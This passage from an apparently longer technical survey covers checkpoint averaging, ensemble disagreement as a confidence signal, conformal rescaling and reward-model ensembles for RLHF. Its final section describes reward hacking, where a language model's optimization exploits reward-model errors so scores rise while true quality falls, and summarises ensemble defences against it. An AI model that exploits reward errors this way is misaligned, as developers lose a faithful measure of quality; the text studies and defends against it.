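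Averaging the weights of two networks is almost the same as averaging their outputs when the weights are close together. Suppose a network's output is the product of its two weights. Networks with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both output 3, but a network with their average weights, (2, 2), outputs 4. Networks with weights (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9) both output 3.99, and their average weights are also (2, 2). The second two networks are a tenth as far apart as the first two, and the discrepancy is a hundredth as large, 0.01 instead of 1.

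Checkpoints saved close together in one training run usually meet this condition. Runs that branch off from the same pretrained network often do too.

### Why averaging checkpoints helps

During training, each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so the weights keep bouncing around a good solution. Suppose the best value of one weight is 0 and the loss is the square of the weight. Checkpoints with weights of 1 and −1 both have a loss of 1, but averaging the two weights gives 0, which has a loss of 0.

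Lowering the learning rate also reduces the bouncing, because it makes the steps smaller. Most training runs already lower it toward the end, so it isn't obvious that averaging adds anything.

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested this on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition, image classification and the reconstruction of medical scans. They compared a plain average of the most recent checkpoints with a running average that gives older weights less and less influence. A gradually updated target network is an average of the second kind.

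Both kinds of averaged network reached a fixed target score in about 78% of the steps the ordinary network needed. Across all the tasks, averaging would save about 15% of the computing time if developers know the target in advance and stop training when the network reaches it. The best averaging window covered about 1% of the training run. Shorter windows removed less noise, and longer ones included outdated weights.

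When every run used its full training budget, averaging improved the final scores only slightly. The learning rate explains why. In a speech recognition test, averaging helped a great deal when the learning rate stayed high, but added little once the rate had fallen to zero. Ajroldi and colleagues conclude that averaging a network has much the same effect as decaying the learning rate faster.

The resemblance has limits. On six of the seven tasks, averaging with a constant learning rate gave worse results than lowering the rate. The exception was the scan reconstruction task, where results varied widely between runs. In these tests, the average did not affect training, so each run always continued from the noisy weights.

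### Merging the checkpoints of language models

Developers of language models often call weight averaging "checkpoint merging". They use it to see progress during training more clearly and to produce the final model.

Test scores fluctuate during training, which makes it hard to tell which of two training methods is better. To steady the scores, *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) merged the most recent checkpoints before each test, while training continued from the unmerged weights. It measured steadiness with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later model scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if the order is random.

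With checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart, τ averaged 0.32 over 14 tests without merging. It rose to 0.49 when four checkpoints were merged and 0.58 with eight, but fell to 0.51 with twelve. Results for individual tests were uneven. On a set of Chinese mathematics problems, τ was 0.22 without merging, then 0.70, 0.68 and 0.25 with four, eight and twelve checkpoints. Some of the steadiness comes from overlap, since two successive merges of eight checkpoints share seven of them.

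A simple moving average of the test scores would also smooth the curve, but it would lag behind a model that is still improving. In an example that Wang, Tian and colleagues plotted, a merge of five checkpoints scored higher than the best of the five, which an average of their scores could never do.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of the second use. The developers of A.X K2, a language model with 688 billion parameters, merged the final six checkpoints as the last step of pretraining, giving more weight to the newer ones. The checkpoints were 25 updates apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens, so the window covered roughly 8 billion of the 8.2 trillion tokens in pretraining.

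SK Telecom reports that the merged model consistently outperformed each of the six checkpoints. The learning rate was still a tenth of its peak at this point, which fits the finding that averaging helps most when the rate hasn't fallen to zero.

Merging checkpoints can fail when they span too much of training. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) merged checkpoints from two public language models trained at a constant learning rate. For the larger model, with about 9 billion parameters, the paper compared different weightings of 40 checkpoints spanning 1.56 trillion tokens. A plain average scored more than 30 points lower on mathematics than the paper's own weighting, partly because the averaged model failed to generate usable answers.

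The QAM method keeps the average age of the checkpoints the same but puts less weight on the oldest and newest. For example, when merging three checkpoints, it changes weights of ½, 0 and ½, from oldest to newest, to ¼, ½ and ¼. When applied to a plain average of 40 checkpoints, it puts nearly all the weight on about ten in the middle of the window. For short windows, the choice of weighting made little difference.

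The QAM merges beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons and the best single checkpoint in the window in 147. The second comparison is demanding because the best checkpoint was chosen separately for each test after the scores were known.

Wang, Kong and colleagues designed the weights to approximate the result of training with smaller steps. They prove that the approximation can't be perfect in general. Two training problems can produce the same checkpoints but different results under smaller steps, because the checkpoints contain no information about places the run never visited. This helps explain why averaging doesn't fully replace a lower learning rate.

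### Why K checkpoints count for fewer than K

The variance of an average falls by a factor of K only when the errors are uncorrelated. Checkpoints from one run usually share some of their error, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. If the fluctuations of any two have correlation ρ, K checkpoints reduce the variance only as much as

K_eff = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent ones would. With ρ = 0.2, six checkpoints count as three. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 1.7, and even an unlimited number would count as only two.

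Saving checkpoints further apart reduces the correlation between their fluctuations. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that the fluctuations in their checkpoints are almost independent because the checkpoints are far apart and, in theory, correlations fade exponentially over time. The six checkpoints in A.X K2 are much closer together, so their fluctuations are probably more correlated. But widely spaced checkpoints are harder to merge and include older, less trained weights.

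Correlated fluctuations are one limit on checkpoint averaging. A training run may also drift towards one of several good solutions and stay near it. Every late checkpoint then has the same offset, which averaging more checkpoints from that run cannot remove.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, separate these two kinds of variation. They assume that all the checkpoints lie in one bowl-shaped region of the loss. For N independent runs with K checkpoints from each, the variance term in the expected loss is then

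(between-run variance)/N + (within-run variance)/(N × K_eff).

The between-run part is the offset that stays with a run, and the within-run part is the fluctuation around it. Together they make up the seed variance of a single checkpoint. Suppose the seed variance of 6 from the opening example consists of 3 between runs and 3 within them, and the fluctuations have a correlation of 0.2. Adding the data variance of 2 gives these totals:

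| Networks averaged | Data | Between runs | Within runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Six checkpoints from one run | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| One checkpoint from each of six runs | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Six checkpoints from each of six runs | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.67 |

Averaging six separate runs reduces variance far more than averaging six checkpoints from one run, but it takes six times as much training compute. Checkpoints require almost no extra compute, so it makes sense to average them within each run as well.

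Huang, Tian and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 7.9 billion parameters. They started several runs from the same pretrained checkpoint, each with a change such as a new data order, learning rate or optimizer. They kept only runs whose training loss stayed within 1% of the standard run's. From each run they took the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, averaged them, and then averaged the results across runs.

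The best merge from a single run scored 68.55 on a broad set of tests. Merging several shorter runs that together used the same number of training tokens scored 68.72. Merging several full-length runs, which used more computation, scored 68.96. Merging only the final checkpoint of each full-length run scored 68.67. The ranking agrees with the theory, but the scores are close and each comes from its method's best configuration, so chance and selection may account for part of the differences.

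In another test, Huang, Tian and colleagues merged twelve checkpoints each time. Taking six from each of two runs worked better than taking all twelve from one run at every stage they compared. The gain therefore didn't come from merging more checkpoints, but the two runs together had used twice as much training.

Merging two runs helped more when the runs had moved in different directions. Across pairs of runs, the correlation between the similarity of the directions and the gain from averaging was −0.80. Adding runs kept improving the best score, from 68.79 with two to 69.08 with five, but each one helped less than the last. Adding more checkpoints from each run eventually made the result worse, because the extra checkpoints were weaker. The best merges contained about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total.

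All these runs started from the same pretrained network, so averaging them cannot remove the errors that came from it, and their spread doesn't measure those errors. The same was true in Jain and Bates's tests with pretrained models.

### Why the spread of checkpoints is no substitute for separate runs

Checkpoints are so cheap that it is tempting to treat them as an ensemble and use their spread to measure seed variance. In the example above, this would give a figure that is much too small. The offset that a run keeps is the same in all its checkpoints, so it cancels when they are compared with one another. Part of the fluctuation cancels as well. The expected variance among six checkpoints is

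within-run variance × (1 − ρ) = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4,

while the true seed variance is 6. The data variance of 2 is missing too, as it would be in a deep ensemble.

The spread across checkpoints also depends on how training ends. If the learning rate falls to zero, the last checkpoints become nearly identical, even if another seed would have led to a very different network. If the network is still improving, the spread includes that improvement and may be too large. The spread was too small in Fort and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, where the checkpoints agreed closely.

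Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, use a simple model to estimate how much error a checkpoint shares with the finished network. Suppose a network's prediction is just the average of the training examples it has seen for an input, and each example has variance v. A checkpoint has seen m₀ examples, and the finished network has seen those and others, m₁ in all. The covariance between the two predictions is v/m₁, so the variance of their difference is

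v/m₀ + v/m₁ − 2v/m₁ = v/m₀ − v/m₁.

If the less trained network came from a separate run, the two networks would share no examples, and the variance of their difference would be v/m₀ + v/m₁. With v = 1, m₀ = 50 and m₁ = 100, the variance is 0.01 for a checkpoint from the same run and 0.03 for a separate run. With m₀ = 80, the variances are 0.0025 and 0.0225, so the separate run's is nine times as large.

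Backour and colleagues tested this indirectly with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Guidance improves the images by exaggerating the difference between a strong model's prediction and a weaker one's. A smaller difference needs more exaggeration. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their seed, and took the weaker model either from the strong model's own run or from the same point in the other run.

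A checkpoint from the same run needed more exaggeration only if it had completed at least half of the strong model's training. Even then, the effect was smaller than the formula predicts, probably because examples don't have equal influence in real training. Each new batch changes the weights, so the influence of early examples fades. An early checkpoint therefore shares less error with the finished network, but it has also had less training, so the difference between them reflects learning as well as chance.

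## Disagreement between members as a confidence signal

Separately trained networks measure seed variance better than checkpoints do. But someone who relies on a network's output usually wants to know whether it is wrong, and seed variance is only part of the error. Disagreement between the networks can still serve as a warning if it tends to be high where errors are large.

### Order, size and unfamiliar inputs

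The requirements for disagreement between members depend on how it is used. An engineer who can check only a tenth of a network's outputs needs disagreement to rank them by error. A lower confidence bound also requires the size of the disagreement to be right. An exploring agent mainly needs disagreement to rise in unfamiliar states, even if its estimates there are accurate.

The usual test of ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the disagreements with the order of the errors. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an ensemble's standard deviations on four inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and its errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, even though every error is ten times the standard deviation. *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that rank correlations complement calibration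 tests but don't replace them.

Researchers count how often the error is smaller than the standard deviation of the members' predictions to test whether that standard deviation is the right size. If errors are normally distributed, 68% should be within one standard deviation and 95% within two. In the example, no errors are within two standard deviations.

One test of disagreement is whether it is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A signal can do well on this test but badly on the others, as the random cosine priors did in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' regression experiments.

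Even a perfect signal wouldn't have a rank correlation of 1 with individual errors, because an uncertain estimate can be right by luck. If errors are normally distributed and one input's standard deviation is twice another's, the first input has the larger error only about 70% of the time. A moderate correlation can therefore still indicate a good signal. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that predict the pressure on a car's surface in place of slow engineering simulations, and reported rank correlations between uncertainty and error from about 0.55 to 0.73. One method, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network, had a correlation of 0.56 on one car shape even though its typical errors were about four times the predicted size.

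### Noise in the disagreement itself

An ensemble of K members estimates the variance of its outputs from only K numbers. If the outputs are normally distributed, the relative standard error of this estimate is

√(2/(K − 1)).

This is 71% for 5 members, 47% for 10 and 20% for 50. Getting it down to 10% would take 201 members.

With five members, the estimated standard deviations of two inputs with the same true variance will differ by a factor of two or more about a fifth of the time. If one input's true variance is twice the other's, an ensemble of five ranks them correctly about 74% of the time, and an ensemble of 50 about 99% of the time.

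The noise in a small ensemble's variance estimates matters less when the true variances differ by a factor of a hundred, as they may between familiar and very unfamiliar inputs. A small ensemble can therefore rank the inputs in a varied test set well by uncertainty but still be unreliable for deciding whether to trust a single output.

### Errors that all members share

More members reduce the noise, but they don't reveal an error that every member makes. Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 14, 15 and 16. Their variance is 0.67, while the squared error of their mean is 25. The members' own squared errors are 16, 25 and 36, which average 25.67. These numbers fit the identity behind bagging, which we can rearrange as

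squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − disagreement.

The squared error of an ensemble's mean equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the variance of their predictions computed by dividing by K, the number of members. If the average error stays the same, more disagreement therefore means a more accurate mean. For example, if the true value is 10, members that predict 7, 10 and 13 have a variance of 6, but their mean is exactly right. Disagreement is a useful warning only if the members' errors also tend to be larger where they disagree. The identity doesn't guarantee this, so it needs testing in each application.

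Members can share an error because they learned from the same misleading data or because none of them can represent the right answer. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) demonstrated the second cause by fitting a curve with networks of different sizes. With large networks, the ensemble's variance was a good guide to its uncertainty. Smaller networks couldn't fit the whole curve, and their disagreement didn't reflect the resulting errors, even near the training data. Networks that also learned to predict the variance of their own errors identified these errors within the range of the training data.

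Another remedy is to measure the shared part of the error directly, where a target is available. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, did this to decide which stored transitions a value ensemble should learn from next. They add the squared distance between the ensemble's mean and the target to the disagreement, and give each transition the priority

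½ log[ 1 + (squared distance + disagreement) / noise variance ].

If the target in the example is 10 and the noise variance is 10, the priority is 0.64. Disagreement alone would give a priority of 0.03, so the agent would rarely replay a transition on which its estimate is badly wrong. Across 57 Atari games, an ensemble with ten heads had a higher median score with this rule than when it chose transitions by the size of their TD error.

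This correction works only for transitions already in memory, because a new input has no target. And if the ensemble is also wrong about the next state, its prediction can be close to the TD target but far from the true value.

### Young's two results

The way members are trained can also make their disagreement too small or too large. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves one result for each case.

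In the first case, disagreement between members collapses. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines how labels behave at place B: 90% of them are 1 if it came up heads, and 10% if tails. At place A, each label is a fair coin flip whatever the result of the toss. The task is to predict a label at B, but all the data come from A. These data contain no information about the toss, so the epistemic uncertainty stays the same however much data there is.

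In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty correctly, half the members would predict 90% and half would predict 10%. Their average prediction, 50%, has an entropy of 0.693 using natural logarithms, and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the true epistemic uncertainty.

Young considers networks that train on many random versions of this problem. The hidden toss comes up heads in half of them, so predicting 50% gives the lowest average loss, and training moves every member towards that prediction. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

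The proof assumes that training finds a single best prediction for the input in question. This can happen in models that train on many related tasks to learn a new one from a few examples. The assumption doesn't hold for an ordinary deep ensemble that trains only on data from A, because nothing in its training would move its members' predictions towards 50% at B.

Young's other result is closer to that case. Take a linear model with 60 weights and only 20 data points, which contain no noise. Training adjusts the weights in the 20 directions that the data determine and leaves them at their random starting values in the other 40. If α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and x⊥ is the part of an input x that lies in the 40 untouched directions, the variance across members is

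α² ‖x⊥‖².

The correct variance depends on how large the true weights are likely to be. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖x⊥‖². Doubling α makes disagreement four times as large, even though the data and the problem are unchanged. Ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty. The linear example supports this for the size of the disagreement. But the two variances differ by the same factor, α²/τ², for every input, so disagreement ranks inputs in the same order as epistemic uncertainty does, and it is zero where the data fully determine the prediction. The result is therefore a strong objection to using disagreement to measure the amount of uncertainty, but a much weaker objection to using it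 to rank inputs or detect unfamiliar ones.

The formula also helps explain why prior functions are useful. If the starting weights come from the right prior, α equals τ and the disagreement has the right size. But in an ordinary ensemble, the starting weights also have to suit training, which may work best at a different scale. Osband and colleagues suggest that a separate prior function helps by keeping these two roles apart.

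*The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that prior functions were crucial for improving on the joint predictions of plain deep ensembles. However, its prior functions came from the same random process that generated the data, which is ideal but rarely possible in practice. Prior functions probably wouldn't prevent the collapse towards 50% either, since each member would learn to cancel its prior at B.

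Disagreement among value networks also tends to fall during training. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) found this on simulated control tasks, particularly when it measured disagreement relative to the growing Q-values. The members may have learned the right values or settled on the same wrong ones, so the fall isn't evidence of accuracy.

Jain and Bates found that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, but they compared disagreement between members with the spread of a larger ensemble. Because they didn't compare it with actual errors, their finding doesn't settle whether disagreement is a reliable confidence signal.

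### Learned models of an environment

Disagreement can be compared directly with prediction error in world models, networks that predict what will happen after a series of actions, because the real outcome can be observed. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a world model for a four-legged robot. The model's developers train the robot's policy inside it and reduce the reward where five predictors disagree.

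Disagreement between members ranked the forecast errors with a rank correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps. Part of this is easy to achieve because errors grow with the length of the forecast, so counting steps would also give a decent ranking. But disagreement ranked the errors better than the step count did at every horizon from eight steps on.

The standard deviation was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors over 100 steps fell within one standard deviation, when 68% should have. Reaching 68% would have required a standard deviation 6.6 times as large for one step, 31 times for 100 steps and 42 times for 368 steps.

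Singh identifies two likely causes. The five predictors share most of their network, so their disagreement can't reflect errors in the shared part. The software also feeds the average prediction back to all five after each step. They therefore start the next step from the same point and, as with shared targets in TD learning, their differences don't build up as the errors do. When each predictor continued from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. These results come from one robot with one gait, and possibly from the same data that trained the model.

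Even the ranking can fail when the agent behaves differently from the data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors trained from different random starts on Cheetah, the simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the robot's actions, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. A follow-up varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the policy's behavior.

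This is a serious problem for planning because planners often consider unusual actions. One fix is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far the situation is from the training data. For these five predictors, weighting the two equally slightly improved the ranking overall. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting, to two other kinds of world model. The table gives the rank correlations with error.

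| World model | Disagreement | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The correction made the ranking slightly worse both times. Both tests used the same task, so another correction might work better elsewhere. But a formula that helps one kind of model needs new tests before anyone relies on it for another kind.

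### Image classifiers and larger single networks

Disagreement between image classifiers rises on unfamiliar images, but each classifier also spreads its probability more evenly across classes on those images. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement provides any information about uncertainty that this spread does not.

One measure of a prediction's uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. With this measure, the uncertainty of the ensemble's mean prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. For example, if there are two classes and two members give the first class a 90% and a 50% chance, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. Their mean prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, so their disagreement is 0.08.

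Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles by comparing familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it should have been higher on the unfamiliar images. The differences were at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. Disagreement rose on unfamiliar images only because the individual members were less certain about them.

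They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. They measured improvement with the Brier score, a squared error for class probabilities, so the identity above applies and disagreement equals the ensemble's gain over its average member. High disagreement therefore occurs mostly on images where a larger network would also do better.

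These results weaken the case for using an ensemble just to detect unfamiliar images. They apply less to Q-networks, which usually output a single number, with no uncertainty estimate that disagreement between members could duplicate.

### Networks that barely disagree

Ensembles of some kinds of network show hardly any disagreement to use as a confidence signal. Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as roads in a traffic network, by repeatedly combining each item's vector with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested deep ensembles of these networks on eight data sets and found very little disagreement between members on any of them.

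An ensemble of image networks typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. For the graph ensembles, the gain was below 1% on classification tasks and usually around 5% on regression. Most of the regression gain came from a more accurate mean. On two of the three main regression tasks, combining the ensemble's mean with the predicted variance of one randomly chosen member worked about as well as the full ensemble.

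The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate than those of a baseline that gave every road the same normal distribution, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that its log loss (lower is better) was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, scored 0.98.

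Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothing. All members fit the training data, so they nearly agree at the items with known answers. Each member also gives neighbouring items similar predictions, so its distance from the ensemble's mean can change only gradually from one item to the next. Suppose five roads lie in a row and the speeds on the first and last are known. If a member's distance from the mean is 0 at both ends and changes by at most 0.1 between neighbours, it can't exceed 0.2 on the middle road. They prove a general bound on disagreement that depends on how smooth the predictions are and how well the graph connects each item to the training data.

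This agreement would be justified if the true values were equally smooth and the members were right. But in tests of two of the ensembles on data unlike the training data, errors grew and the gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

### Disagreement as a reward

In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations and can get lost once it makes a mistake that the demonstrator never made. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, used an ensemble to keep a simulated racing car in familiar situations. The method works as follows:

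1. Train five policies to copy the demonstrations, each on its own bootstrap resample.
2. Measure their disagreement on the demonstrated steps, and set a threshold that 98% of these steps fall below.
3. Let a learner drive, with a reward of 1 when disagreement is below the threshold and −1 when it is above.

Using disagreement this way helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With a single demonstration, it improved the average score over plain copying by 61% or 112%, depending on which expert provided the demonstration. With 20 demonstrations, the score was 6% higher than plain copying for one expert and 7% lower for the other.

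These gains depend on a favourable choice of checkpoint. Petrazzini and Antonelo kept the checkpoint with the best recent racing score, which an agent without access to the true score couldn't do. By the end of training, performance had dropped sharply, in one case from 802 to 218. Each setting also had only one training run.

The signal failed more clearly for learners whose policies could only produce actions within the allowed range. Disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car left the track, so the reward was nearly always 1 and gave the learner little guidance. This may be partly because the formula multiplies disagreement by the size of the action, so halving the action divides the result by four. The other learners often proposed actions far outside the allowed range, which made the threshold easier to cross. Larger ensembles didn't stop the decline in performance.

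### Conformal rescaling

When disagreement ranks inputs well but is too large or too small, the natural fix is to rescale it using cases with known answers. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that errors are normally distributed.

Suppose an engineer sets aside 19 such cases, divides the ensemble's error on each by the ensemble's standard deviation, and takes the 18th smallest ratio. If this ratio is 4, the interval for a new input is the ensemble's mean plus or minus 4 standard deviations. The new input's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so the interval has an 18/20, or 90%, probability of containing the true value.

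The guarantee requires the new case to come from the same source as the others. It also holds only on average over inputs, so the intervals may be too wide on most inputs and much too narrow on a few. In the example where the truth is 10 and the members predict 14, 15 and 16, the standard deviation is 0.82. A multiplier of 4 gives an interval from 11.7 to 18.3, which still doesn't contain 10. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help where disagreement is unrelated to error, as it was for Cheetah's random actions.

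Singh tried this rescaling on the four-legged robot, with a separate multiplier for each forecast length because the required value grew from 6.6 to 42. Multipliers fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But at 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. For models tested on episodes outside their training data, the overall share within one standard deviation at 100 steps was 67%, but individual results were often far off.

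Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses a similar calculation to adjust how cautious an offline agent is in each state. The method builds on IQL and holds back some logged transitions. For each of these it computes

| r + γV(s′) − V(s) |,

where V is the ensemble's mean value estimate. It then divides the disagreement in every state by a high quantile of these gaps. A result above 1 marks a state as poorly covered and makes the agent more cautious there. If the quantile is 2, a standard deviation of 0.6 becomes 0.3, and a standard deviation of 3 becomes 1.5.

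Upadhyay describes this as a global rescaling that makes disagreement comparable across tasks, not a guarantee for each state. It also can't detect every error in the values, because the gap compares the ensemble's estimates with one another. Suppose the true values are 9 in the current state and 10 in the next, with no reward and γ = 0.9. Estimates of 9 and 10 give a gap of 0, but so do estimates of 18 and 20, which are twice the true values.

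UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated robot tasks, compared with a published 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for the best method in the comparison, which uses a much larger ensemble. On replay data from Hopper, a hopping robot, removing the rescaling lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. This is weak evidence that the rescaling caused the improvement, because each of those two scores comes from a single run and UNIQ scored 101.6 on the same task in the main results. The method also subtracts a multiple of the unscaled disagreement from its value targets, and Upadhyay had to choose that multiple separately for each task.

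Rescaling doesn't help with the hidden coin toss. The members all predict 50% at place B, and this is already perfectly calibrated because the hidden toss is fair, so labels there are 1 half the time across many versions of the problem. The members' disagreement is near zero, and any multiple of it is still near zero. More data from place A wouldn't help either, but Young proves that ten labels from place B would reduce the expected uncertainty from 0.368 to below 0.01.

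## Ensembles of reward models for language models

No formula measures how helpful a language model's answer is, so developers train a network to imitate human judgement. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

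1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

A reward model scores a finished answer, regardless of which policy produced it. A value function predicts the remaining reward from some point, such as halfway through an answer, if a particular policy, here the language model, continues from there. Some RLHF systems use both and train a value network to predict the reward model's score. An error in the reward model changes the goal of training, and even a perfect value network would reproduce that error.

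### How optimization selects errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose all the answers are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The winning score is then too high by 0.56 on average with 2 answers, 1.5 with 10 and 2.5 with 100. This winner's curse also inflates Q-learning's targets.

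If the answers' true quality varies as much as the reward model's errors do, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average answer is due to error. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would reduce that share to a sixth.

In this example the winner is still better than average. Real optimization can make answers worse, because the search for high scores favours unusual answers, and a reward model may be accurate only on typical ones, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out. Researchers use the term over-optimization for the point beyond which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, and reward hacking for exploiting a reward model's errors. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

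### Ten reward models on the same data

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tested how much scores depend on chance by training ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs. The models scored identical answers from a standard benchmark. The variance of the ten scores for one answer ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4. The standard deviation was typically about 2 points, as large as the gap between two answers' scores that corresponds to an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

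Scores can also differ between models without affecting the predicted preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt, for example, changes none of the predictions. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed each model's score difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. These differences also varied substantially across models, so constant offsets don't fully explain the variation in scores.

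The ten models shared one network except for their output layers. The researchers trained one model based on Gemma 2B, froze everything except its output layer, and attached nine more output layers. They then trained all ten layers together for half a pass through the data. Ten separate networks might disagree more, because these models share every error in the frozen part. But the output layers saw the same batches, so they differed mainly in their starting weights, and the short training may have left much of that difference in place. As in any deep ensemble, the variance across the models leaves out data variance.

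Their training method uses the variance to control how far the language model can move. If π(y) is an answer's current probability and π₀(y) its starting probability, ordinary training maximizes the average of

score − log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ],

while the variance-aware version maximizes the average of

mean score − variance × log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ].

If training doubles an answer's probability, the penalty is 0.69 when the variance is 1 and 2.8 when the variance is 4. Training can therefore change the probability of an answer most when the ensemble's members give it similar scores.

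Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with ordinary training and another 80 with the variance-aware method, treating a larger reward model's scores as the truth. Ordinary training left 29% of the copies worse than the starting model, compared with 5% for the variance-aware method. The method made the results more dependable without significantly changing their average quality. However, most of the variances were probably well above 1, which would also make the penalty stronger overall, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of targeting doubtful answers.

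### Combining the members' scores

An ensemble has to turn several scores into one. There are three common rules:

- **Mean:** average the scores.
- **Minimum:** take the lowest score, which is safe as long as one member doesn't overestimate the answer.
- **Variance penalty:** subtract λ times the variance from the mean. This resembles the lower confidence bound in offline reinforcement learning, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

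Here are three answers on which the rules disagree, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 2 | **7** | 2 | 0.7 |
| B | 10, 4, 4 | 6 | **4** | 2.0 |
| C | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 | **3.7** |

The mean selects A, although one member scores it very low. The minimum selects B. The variance penalty selects C, even though no member scores C above B, because the first member's unusually high score for B raises B's variance and therefore its penalty.

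Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

−β log( average of e^(−score/β) ).

The formula gives the worst average that an adversary could produce by shifting weight towards the low-scoring members, where β sets the penalty for shifting. The result is close to the mean score when β is very large and to the minimum when β is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

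With β = 1, the exact formula gives A, B and C scores of 3.1, 4.4 and 3.7, so it chooses B. The variance penalty gave B only 2.0, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that no reweighting of the members could produce a score that low. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the shape of a distribution from a few scores.

### Two founding studies

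Measuring over-optimization requires a true reward for comparison, and human ratings are expensive. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This model labelled pairs of answers, and some experiments flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The labels were used to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests. The members started from the same pretrained network and trained on all the preference data, but each had a different random output layer and saw the data in a different order.

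In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. There was no over-optimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty, but there was some when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

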